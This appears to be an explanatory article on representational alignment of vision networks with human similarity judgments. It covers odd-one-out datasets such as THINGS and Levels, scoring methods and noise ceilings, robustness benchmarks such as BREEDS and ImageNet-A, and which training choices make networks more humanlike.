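# Does aligning vision models with human similarity judgments make them more robust?

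## What are representations, similarity judgments and robustness?

A vision network is a computer program that takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and computes a description of it, usually the name of the object it shows. Training sets the network's millions of adjustable numbers, usually using a large collection such as ImageNet, whose standard version sorts more than a million photographs into 1,000 classes. These networks are very accurate on new photographs similar to the training data, but their accuracy often falls sharply on photographs that differ from it systematically, while people's accuracy barely changes.

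Networks and people also differ in which pictures they treat as similar. People shown a lizard, a dog and a leaf tend to pair the lizard with the dog, while a network may pair the lizard with the leaf. Researchers have recently asked whether these two differences are linked, so that a network whose similarity judgments are closer to people's would also be more accurate on unfamiliar images.

### Representations and cosine similarity

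A network processes an image in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer gives one score per class. To study how a network organizes images, researchers usually use the list from the second-to-last layer. That list, typically at least several hundred numbers long, is the image's *representation*, or embedding.

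The numbers serve as coordinates, so every image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Single coordinates rarely mean much by themselves, and the information is in where the points lie relative to one another. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that scored highest along individual coordinates and along randomly chosen directions, and found that the random directions gave equally sensible groups.

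The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an invented network has only two coordinates, one that is higher for green, scaly or leafy textures and one that is higher for animals. If the lizard is at (4, 2), the leaf at (5, 0) and the dog at (1, 4), the lizard's similarity is 0.89 to the leaf but only 0.65 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Moving the lizard to (2, 4) changes these figures to 0.45 and 0.98, which makes the leaf the odd one out, as most people would judge it to be.

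*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another), placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, by two of the same researchers (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), gives another example. When the task is to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, while most vision models choose the cat.

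Some evidence suggests that this tendency is general. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset with 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier. It identified a small set of properties that predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters judged that most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as food, technology or animals. In VGG-16 and four other networks, a larger share than in people concerned appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or mixed appearance with meaning.

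*Representational alignment* is how closely the similarities between a network's representations of images match human judgments of how similar those images are. The term does not refer to alignment with human values or intentions.

### Why training need not produce a humanlike arrangement

Vision networks fall into three broad families according to what they learn from. Supervised networks learn to predict the class labels that people gave the images. Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels, for instance by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. Image/text networks, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match images with their captions.

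These tasks do little to determine how broad categories are arranged relative to one another, which is the *global structure* of the space. (*Local structure* is which images are each other's nearest neighbours.) *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) explains why. To sort images into 1,000 classes, a classifier needs representations in which a flat boundary can separate each class from the rest, but the objective doesn't reward placing similar classes close together, such as tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

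The second common type of objective is contrastive: it pulls matching pairs together and pushes everything else apart. For a lizard photograph, a standard form of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{e^{s_{+}/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

where $s_{+}$ is the similarity to its partner (an altered copy, or the caption), the $s_k$ are the similarities to all the other items, and $\tau$ is a small constant. Let $\tau$ be 0.1. A partner at similarity 0.9 contributes about 8,100 to the denominator. A leaf at 0.2 contributes about 7 and a dog at 0.1 about 3, so moving either of them farther off hardly changes the loss. Swapping them, so that the dog is the nearer one, does not change it at all, since the sum is the same. The loss does push away items that are very close, but once a cluster of images is far from the others, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, its exact location has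 almost no effect.

The same paper notes that ImageNet classifiers still roughly cluster their classes into larger groups, probably because related things often look alike and because the networks' design favours certain solutions. The influence of appearance would also explain the lizard example, since the lizard is related to the dog but looks more like the leaf. The gap has not closed with newer models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared vision models with several kinds of human judgment and found that the models generally agreed with people less on coarse, semantic similarity than on fine visual similarity.

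Two procedures test what a representation is useful for without changing the network. A *linear probe* is a linear model trained on the frozen representations to predict some label. *Few-shot learning* means learning a new classification task from a few labelled examples per class, or from one in the "one-shot" case. Both use such a simple classifier that success depends mostly on how the representations are already arranged.

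### Kinds of robustness and their test sets

A vision model is robust if it stays accurate when the test images differ from its training images. Accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training images is called *out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization*. Researchers have built separate test sets for many kinds of difference.

In **subpopulation shift**, the classes stay the same, but the training and test images come from different subclasses. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) give the example of a network that has learned "dog" from poodles and terriers and is then shown a Dalmatian. They grouped ImageNet's classes into superclasses, using a hand-corrected version of the word hierarchy WordNet, and randomly split the subclasses of each superclass into a training half and a test half. In Entity-30, one of the resulting benchmarks, the superclass "saurian" has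 four kinds of lizard for training and four other kinds for testing.

| BREEDS set | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

To check that the task was fair, the team showed people training images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort test images between the two. People lost little accuracy on the unseen subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the loss was within the margin of error. Standard networks, which had the harder task of choosing among all the superclasses, lost more than 30% in most cases. Retraining a network's last layer on the new subclasses recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the loss comes partly from the representations and not just from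 the labels attached to them.

**Natural adversarial examples** are unmodified photographs selected because models misclassify them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by downloading large numbers of pictures and discarding every one that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after this filter, and the team kept 80 after further sorting. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. Many errors came from colour, texture and background. Classifiers labelled successive pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

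**Renditions and sketches.** ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes to 63.9% on the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch contains 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues collected it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) to remove cues that networks rely on. For example, sea turtles mostly appear in photographs with water and tortoises with land, so a network can tell them apart without using the animal's shape, but a line drawing usually shows neither water nor land.

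**Corruptions.** ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions reduce image quality without changing the object or scene.

**Re-collected test images.** ImageNet-V2 was intended to be the mildest shift of all. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered 10,000 new images, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The new images seem to have been slightly harder, since accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level when only the easiest candidates were chosen. A later reanalysis, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, corrected for statistical bias in the selection and put the drop at 3.6%.

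An **adversarial perturbation** is a tiny change to an image's pixels, computed to make the network fail. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described the effect, searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network assign image $x + r$ to a wrong class of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice, and got the network to label a range of different pictures "ostrich". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, distinguishes corruption robustness, the average accuracy over kinds of damage that nobody has tailored to the network, from adversarial robustness, the accuracy that remains under the worst change within a small size limit.

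A model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on another. Adversarial training, which feeds a network perturbed images so that it learns to resist them, raised the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6% and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. So a claim that a method "improves robustness" is hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used.

### The hypothesis and its rival

Muttenthaler and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, argue that the missing global structure likely contributes to networks' poor generalization. Their reasoning is roughly that human categories tend to group things that behave alike, even when they look different. Lizards and dogs, for example, both move, eat and breathe. Most labels that people want a network to apply follow such categories. If the network's space keeps the members of a category together, a boundary drawn around a few of them will probably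 include the others too. A network given one picture of a lizard as its example of "animal" will extend the label to dogs if lizards lie near dogs in its space, but to leaves if they lie near leaves.

*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) provided early support for part of this. It built the class hierarchy into networks during training and reported accuracy gains of about 1.7 to 3.5% on Living-17. However, that hierarchy came from the benchmark rather than from human similarity judgments.

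The argument is much stronger for some shifts than for others. BREEDS superclasses are human categories, so a humanlike arrangement of representations has an advantage there. It is less clear why grouping lizards with dogs should help a network recognize a blurred lizard, and even less clear how it would protect the network from a perturbation computed to fool it.

On the rival view, a model can be robust without resembling people. Models that are more accurate on standard tests also tend to be more robust. On ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and Santurkar and colleagues found that more accurate networks also kept a larger share of their accuracy under subpopulation shift. Varied training images and larger networks help too. Combining two methods of distorting the training images cut ResNet-50's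 error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, and a larger network of the same type reached 58.7% without them. None of these results used human similarity judgments. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also points out that a network can match human accuracy while failing on different images, so good performance does not imply resemblance.

It is also not obvious that vision models should copy human judgment. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 preprint of their paper that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, and that matching it perfectly may not always be desirable in a technical system.

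Both views can accept that more humanlike networks are often more robust, because better training data could produce both qualities. They differ on what happens when someone makes a given network more humanlike while changing as little else as possible, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on human judgments. On the rival view, there is no particular reason to expect this to make the network more robust.

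## How are human similarity judgments collected and compared with a network's?

Researchers use a person's choices or ratings to infer how similar that person finds, for example, a lizard and a dog. The result depends partly on the task. A network's score depends on that task, the pictures and the formula for comparing its answers with people's.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd-one-out choices

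The most direct method is to show people two pictures and ask how similar they are. Peterson and colleagues (2018) collected ratings from 0 to 10 for pairs of images within six sets of 120. Five of the sets each cover a single domain, such as animals or fruit, and the sixth mixes domains. A set of 120 images contains 7,140 pairs, few enough for people to rate them all.

In the multi-arrangement task, people move pictures around a computer screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they are. A single arrangement gives a distance for every pair on the screen. Cichy and colleagues (2019) and King and colleagues (2019) each collected such arrangements from 20 people.

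In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to prefer this task to ratings. First, people don't have to use a scale in the same way. With ratings, one person's 7 may be another's 5. Second, people don't need conscious access to how similar two things seem to them. It is much easier to pick a candelabra as the odd one out beside a cat and a dog than to decide whether the similarity of the cat and the dog is a 7 or an 8.

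The largest collection of such choices uses one photograph of each of the 1,854 concrete, nameable objects in the THINGS database. Hebart and colleagues (2020) gathered 1.46 million choices from 5,301 crowdsourced workers. Hebart's team later enlarged the collection to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 2023).

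Even the larger collection covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects. But each choice carries information about three pairs, and there are only about 1.7 million pairs, so each pair appears in about eight of the collected triplets on average.

A simple way to turn choices into similarities is to count them. *From photos to sketches*, which used the same task on photographs and drawings, defines the similarity of two objects as the fraction of times they appeared together in which people rejected the third object. If a cat and a dog appear together eight times and people reject the third object seven times, their similarity is 7/8.

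Each choice records which pair is closest, but not how much closer it is. A large set of choices still leaves little freedom in where the objects can go, because the number of possible comparisons grows at least with the cube of the number of objects. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) cites a result that such comparisons fix the whole arrangement, apart from its overall size, position and orientation, under suitable conditions and as the number of objects grows without limit.

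### Why random triplets mostly test broad categories

Hebart's team drew the THINGS triplets at random, so the three objects rarely have much in common. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, count 205 living things among the 1,854 objects. On that count, about 3.3% of random triplets contain exactly two living things, and most people will probably pick the third object as the odd one out. Only about 0.13%, or one in 750, contain three living things and so test how people compare living things with each other. A network could get all of these wrong with almost no effect on its score.

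To test finer distinctions separately, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels for their 2025 paper. It has three types of triplet, built from ImageNet classes:

- **Coarse-grained** triplets show three images from broadly different categories.
- **Fine-grained** triplets show three images from the same category, so that the choice rests on subtle differences.
- **Class-boundary** triplets show two images of one class and one of another.

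Several people judged each triplet, and the team also recorded their response times, assuming that people take longer when they are less sure.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Rate pairs from 0 to 10 | Six sets of 120 | 7,140 pairs per set |
| Cichy and colleagues | Arrange on a screen | 118 | 20 people |
| King and colleagues | Arrange on a screen | Two sets of 144 (48 categories, three images each) | 20 people |
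| THINGS, first release | Odd one out | 1,854 | 1.46 million choices, 5,301 people |
| THINGS, enlarged | Odd one out | 1,854 | 4.70 million choices, 12,340 people |
| Levels | Odd one out at three levels | ImageNet images | 473 people |

### Scoring a network's choices

A network can do the odd-one-out task without being trained for it. Researchers compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs and treat the image outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. Because the test involves no fitting, researchers don't need to hold data back. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) therefore scored networks on all 4,578,093 choices in the public training and validation sets.

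Accuracy treats a narrow decision and an obvious one alike. To capture the difference, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax function. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, the probability that image $k$ is the odd one out is

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/T}}{e^{S_{ij}/T} + e^{S_{ik}/T} + e^{S_{jk}/T}}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, controls how decisive the probabilities are. Suppose a network gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, cat and candelabra 0.2, and dog and candelabra 0.3. With $T = 1$, the three exponentials are about 2.23, 1.22 and 1.35, which add up to 4.80. Dividing each by the total gives:

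| Closest pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | candelabra | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| cat, candelabra | dog | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| dog, candelabra | cat | 0.3 | 0.28 |

The network chooses the candelabra, as most people would, but assigns it a probability of less than half. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.99 without changing the choice. Temperature therefore affects measures of confidence but not accuracy.

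Researchers use these probabilities mainly to train networks on human choices and to compare a network's uncertainty with people's. In training, they adjust the network to raise the probability of the choices people made. To compare uncertainty on Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the entropy of each triplet's probabilities, which is highest when all three choices are equally likely, and checked whether it was higher on triplets that people took longer over.

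### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Arrangements and ratings give a similarity for every pair of images, so researchers compare them with a network's similarities by *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They put the human similarities in one table and the network's in another, then correlate the matching entries. Each table is symmetric, so they use only half of it.

The usual choice is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each number by its rank. If there are $m$ pairs without ties, and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

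$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Because only the order counts, it makes no difference that one list holds ratings from 0 to 10 and the other holds cosines.

The invented network from the previous section ranks lizard and leaf as the most similar pair, lizard and dog second, and dog and leaf last. Suppose people rank lizard and dog first, lizard and leaf second, and dog and leaf last. Two pairs are each one rank off and the third matches, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. On the odd-one-out measure, the same network gets this triplet wrong. The two measures use related information, but their scores are not interchangeable.

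Like random triplets, RSA gives most of its weight to broad categories. In one of King and colleagues' sets, only 144 of the 10,296 image pairs (1.4%) show two objects of the same category.

Researchers also have to decide which layer of the network to use. In the 2022 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the score of the better of the last two layers for networks trained to classify ImageNet. Mehta and Bonner used 370 of the THINGS objects to choose each network's layer and reported its score on the other 1,484. This is more careful, because picking the best layer on the test data would inflate the score a little.

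### The noise ceiling

People often disagree about which picture is the odd one out. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, a person could reasonably choose any of the three. If 50% of people choose the table and 25% choose each of the others, no method can correctly predict a random person's choice more than 50% of the time. The noise ceiling is the average of this limit over many triplets.

To estimate the best possible score on THINGS, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and arrived at 67.22%, with a margin of about one point. Later papers report 66.67% and 67.8%. Chance is 33%, so the usable range is only about 34 points, and a network that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

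The ceiling for Levels instead measures how often one person's answer matches the majority of the others. The team calculated it by holding out each person's answer in turn for every triplet. Average agreement was 61.92% on coarse-grained triplets, 65.92% on fine-grained ones and 89.21% on class-boundary ones. However, the team scored networks against the majority answer.

Suppose five people judge a triplet, and three choose the candelabra, one the knife and one the table. Each of the three who chose the candelabra agrees with the majority of the other four, and the other two do not, so human agreement is 60%. A network that chooses the candelabra matches the majority and scores 100%. If every triplet were like this one, a network that always gave the most popular answer would beat the human figure by 40 points.

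This explains how some fine-tuned networks in the 2025 paper could score as high as 68.56% on coarse-grained triplets, well above human agreement. Their choices were closer to the average opinion than a typical person's choices are. Human agreement is not an upper limit on such scores, and exceeding it does not mean that the networks judge similarity better than people do. On THINGS, human agreement does limit what a network can be expected to score, because nearly every triplet has only one answer from one person.

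### Recovering the properties behind the choices

Each pair of objects appears only about eight times in the THINGS data, which is too few to estimate its similarity reliably by counting choices. Researchers therefore fit a model with far fewer unknowns. The best-known is SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which gives each object a short list of non-negative numbers. To compute the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their matching numbers and adds the products. The softmax formula turns those similarities into predicted choices, and the fitting procedure adjusts the numbers so that the predictions match people's answers as closely as possible. A penalty pushes every number toward zero unless it improves the predictions.

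The two restrictions make the result easier to interpret. Because no number can be negative, properties can't cancel each other, and two objects are similar only through the properties they share. The penalty leaves most objects at or near zero on most dimensions. Suppose a dimension for animals gives the cat 0.9, the dog 0.8 and the candelabra 0. It adds 0.72 to the similarity of the cat and dog and nothing to the other two pairs. Researchers name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

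SPoSE recovered 49 dimensions, such as "colorful" and "animal-related", from the first 1.46 million choices, and its predictions of new choices came close to the noise ceiling. The enlarged dataset raised the number to 66, almost exactly as the team had forecast, but *THINGS-data* notes that predictive accuracy had already levelled off with the smaller set. The extra choices mostly helped separate finer properties. With 66 dimensions for each of 1,854 objects, SPoSE has to estimate about 122,000 values instead of 1.7 million separate pair similarities.

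VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) is a later method that also estimates how certain each number is, by learning an average and a spread for every object and dimension. It draws many random versions of the numbers from these and averages their predictions to get a probability for each of the three possible choices. VICE can therefore estimate how divided people would be over a triplet that only one person has judged, and researchers can use these estimates to teach a network human uncertainty as well as human choices. VICE predicts about 64% of THINGS choices, roughly three points below the ceiling.

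Both methods learn a separate list of numbers for each object in the dataset, so unlike a vision model, they cannot process a new photograph. These lists summarize the human data, and when researchers apply RSA to THINGS, they usually compute the human table from the lists rather than directly from the choices.

### Can a good score identify the most humanlike network?

Many studies adjust a network's representations before scoring them against human judgments. They multiply the representations by a matrix of weights $W$, chosen so that the resulting similarities predict human choices as well as possible. If the representation has 768 numbers, $W$ has 589,824 adjustable weights. To guard against overfitting, studies usually test the adjusted representations on objects not used to fit $W$.

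The argument for the correction is that a network may represent the right information but weight it differently from people. For example, it may encode that something is an animal but give more weight to its colour. However, such a flexible correction could make very different networks look equally humanlike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, found some sign of this in the THINGS data. After the full correction, several of their 20 networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

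They then tested the procedure on data for which they knew the right answer:

1. They fitted each of the 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices, and adjusted its temperature so that its simulated answers would vary as much as people's do.
2. They picked one corrected network as the source and drew simulated choices from its probabilities, as if it were the human population.
3. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to these simulated choices, including the original version of the source.
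4. They checked whether the source predicted held-out simulated choices better than the other 19 did.

Each network served as the source for 30 random samples of triplets, giving 600 simulated experiments for each dataset size. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time. The procedure found the source in under 20% of experiments with a few thousand triplets, under half with 100,000, and still under 80% with 4.2 million, which is close to the size of the real dataset.

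The procedure often picked one version of CLIP when another network had generated the data. For four of the other networks, an average of more than one competitor predicted the network's data better than the network itself did. Giving every network the same number of weights did not help. The networks that were hardest to identify tended to be those whose arrangement the correction had changed most, so their simulated choices depended more on the fitting than on the original network. With ten more networks included, accuracy levelled off near 70%. The procedure was not much better at the seemingly easier task of identifying whether the source was a supervised, self-supervised or image/text network, which it did correctly 73.7% of the time.

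Restricting the correction made the source easier to identify but lowered accuracy on real human choices, and no setting seems to be best for both. The difficulty is probably greater in practice than in the simulations, where the true model was always one of the 20 candidate networks, because no one thinks any of those networks is a true model of human vision.

A high score after fitting therefore shows that a network's representations contain the information needed to predict human choices, but it is weak evidence that the network organized images in a humanlike way before fitting. Scores without fitting are safer to use when testing whether networks that are already more humanlike are also more robust.

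### Coarse and fine measures can disagree

Even without fitting, which network is most humanlike may depend on the type of triplet. In the 2025 paper, a different unmodified network did best on each type of Levels triplet. DINOv2, a self-supervised network, did best on coarse-grained triplets, its predecessor DINOv1 on fine-grained ones, and ViT-L, a supervised classifier, on class-boundary ones. The last result is unsurprising because ViT-L was trained to tell ImageNet classes apart.

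*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) provides similar indirect evidence. Colin and colleagues measured how easily people could understand the internal features of six vision networks, for example by predicting where in a new image a feature would respond. Networks that agreed more with people on THINGS tended to have more understandable features, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84. For agreement on small visual differences, the correlation was −0.41. Spearman's correlation depends only on rank order, so these different values mean that the two measures of agreement ranked the networks differently. With only six networks, both values are very uncertain, and the negative one was not statistically significant.

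Mehta and Bonner give the clearest demonstration of what produces a high score on THINGS. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into just eight classes by splitting them in half along each of the three main directions of variation in CLIP's representations, then trained a small, old-fashioned network from scratch to tell the classes apart. Its RSA score on THINGS was higher than that of every pretrained network they compared, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large self-supervised model. For 82% of the objects, it also agreed with people better than the same network did when trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

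Training on eight hand-chosen classes also beat the 1,000-class training. The classes combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Splits based on raw pixel values did not work, so the broad classes have to be meaningful.

The result may mean that human vision rests on a few broad distinctions, which is the possibility that interests Mehta and Bonner most. But it also shows a limit of the measure, because a network never trained to tell a tabby from a tiger can score as the most humanlike, although people tell them apart easily. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that human recognition needs far more than eight categories. A high THINGS score mainly shows that a network's global structure is humanlike, so its local structure needs a separate test.

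Average scores can also hide differences between models, because two models can have the same average while succeeding on different images, as *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

### What a single human space leaves out

People's similarity judgments depend on what they think the question is, but all these measures assume a single human arrangement of objects to compare with. THINGS participants received no criterion and went by intuition, and *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) notes that their answers mix how things look with what they are. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an experiment that separated these by asking people different questions about 190 objects. Some people chose which two objects were most alike in appearance, others which two were most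 alike in concept, for instance in what they are used for, and others which two they would most likely find together. Depending on the question, the right pair could be a cup and a saucepan, a cup and a vase, or a cup and a teabag.

How similar two images seem also depends on what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can be grouped with the canoe because both are vehicles, or with the dog because both pictures contain an animal. When a photograph of a deer is shown alongside them, the animals stand out and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

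A fixed point for each image cannot represent this, so they let the context image change how much each direction in the space counts. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most like it. Using the central picture as context improved the prediction of human choices for all six networks they tested, typically by 8 or 9 percentage points. For a version of SigLIP already fine-tuned on human judgments, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 68.5%.

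Part of this gain may come from how Born and colleagues built the test. Nobody in the original experiment picked an odd one out. Instead, the researchers combined the two pictures a person had chosen with one that the person had passed over, and counted the passed-over picture as the odd one out. The central picture had determined the "right" answer, so a method that ignored it was bound to do worse. The experiment shows that context can be modelled, but it does not show how large the effect is in ordinary odd-one-out choices.

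Differences between people are even harder to see in these data. The 12,340 THINGS participants made about 380 choices each on average, far too few to work out any one person's arrangement of 1,854 objects. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, they all came from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, and those who gave their age averaged about 37. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that their 2025 method ignores variation between individuals and cultures.

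The noise ceiling has the same limitation. It treats all disagreement as noise, whether people are guessing or two groups consistently see the objects differently. If half of the participants always grouped objects by use and the other half always by appearance, a model given each participant's group could score well above 67%.

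## Why are some networks closer to human judgments than others?

Some unmodified vision networks do little better than guessing on the THINGS triplets, while others agree with people on more than half of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of networks and concluded that agreement depends heavily on the training data and the training objective (the quantity the network is trained to improve), but hardly at all on the network's architecture (the layout of its layers) or size. Their study is the source of the claim that scaling up vision networks will not by itself make them organize images as people do.

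"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network, the number of images it trains on, or how varied those images are. The evidence differs for each.

### More accurate networks are not more humanlike

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy across all the networks in the 2022 study was only 0.099. AlexNet, a 2012 network, classifies 56.5% of ImageNet test images correctly and agrees with people on 50.5% of triplets. A large vision transformer (ViT) trained on the same photographs classifies 75.1% correctly but agrees with people on only 37.0% of triplets, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

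Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better at finding the odd one out when category labels decide the answer. The team tested this with 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. Two pictures in each triplet came from one group and the third came from another, so the labels determined the right answer without any human judgment. Accuracy on these triplets had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. The advantage of more accurate networks nearly vanishes when people's choices decide the answer. The two datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen also showed no benefit from higher ImageNet accuracy.

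### Changing one thing at a time

Networks usually differ in many ways at once, so the overall correlation can't show what makes some of them more humanlike. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore chose groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The table gives two networks from each group.

| What differs | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | ResNet-50 with label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
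| | ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| Architecture | Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| | NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Size | VGG-11 | 69.0% | 52.0% |
| | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 52.1% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet but seven points apart on human triplets. They differ only in a detail of the classification objective. Label smoothing changes the training target for a dog photograph from "100% dog" to something like "90% dog" and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. Cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between the image's representation and a direction that stands for the class.

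Label smoothing may make networks match human judgments less closely because it rewards equal scores for all the wrong classes. With an ordinary target, a network can score a dog photograph higher for "wolf" than for "candelabra" without much penalty. Label smoothing discourages that difference, but the odd-one-out task requires this kind of information.

Architecture made much less difference. The study compared 16 networks trained with the same objective, and their odd-one-out accuracies were similar even though their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. But all 16 were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, so this controlled comparison doesn't cover transformers such as ViTs. The ViTs in the study that learned from the standard ImageNet labels scored only about 37 to 42% on human triplets, but this doesn't show that transformers are inherently less humanlike,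 because their training recipes differed too.

Small differences in training can matter as much as the objective. The study includes two versions of ResNet-152 from different sources, both trained to classify ImageNet with the standard softmax objective. After a linear correction fitted to human choices, one agreed with people on 56.0% of triplets and the other on 50.7%. The version that agreed less with people was the more accurate classifier, at 82.3% against 79.3%. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore attribute the differences among ImageNet networks to objectives "and other hyperparameters", meaning settings that designers choose for a training run.

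Self-supervised networks also varied, although all of those in the study were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs:

- SimCLR and MoCo-v2 use contrastive objectives. They scored 47.3% and 47.9%.
- Barlow Twins and SwAV match altered copies without pushing other photographs away. They scored 42.4% and 42.3%, despite being better on ImageNet.
- Jigsaw and RotNet learn from puzzles, such as working out how far someone has rotated a picture. They scored just under 40%.

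The team concluded that pushing non-matching images apart improves agreement with people. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of methods that also differ in other ways. Both contrastive networks still scored below the ordinary supervised ResNet-50, which reached 50.9%.

Within a single network, the layer that matches human judgments better can be worse for learning new tasks. In networks trained with the ordinary softmax objective, the final class scores matched human choices better than the second-to-last layer did. But linear classifiers trained on 12 other image datasets were more accurate with the second-to-last layer for nearly every network and dataset.

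### More images, or more varied ones?

The 2022 study includes pairs of ViTs trained with the same architecture and type of objective on two versions of ImageNet. The standard version has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the larger one has about 13 million in roughly 21,000. Training on the larger version raised odd-one-out accuracy from 38.3% to 44.6% for a mid-sized ViT and from 40.3% to 46.2% for a small one. The linear correction raised all these scores, but the mid-sized ViT still scored six points higher when trained on the larger version. A large ViT scored about 51% after the correction with either training set. The larger version has both more images and more classes, so these comparisons don't show which of the two helped.

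Networks trained on still larger collections did best after the linear correction. Image/text networks such as CLIP reached 60 to 61.5%, and so did ViT-G/14, a very large classifier. ViT-G/14 was trained on JFT-3B, Google's private collection of about 3 billion photographs in about 30,000 classes. No ImageNet network got above about 57%. VICE, the model fitted directly to the human choices, reaches 64%, and the ceiling is 67%.

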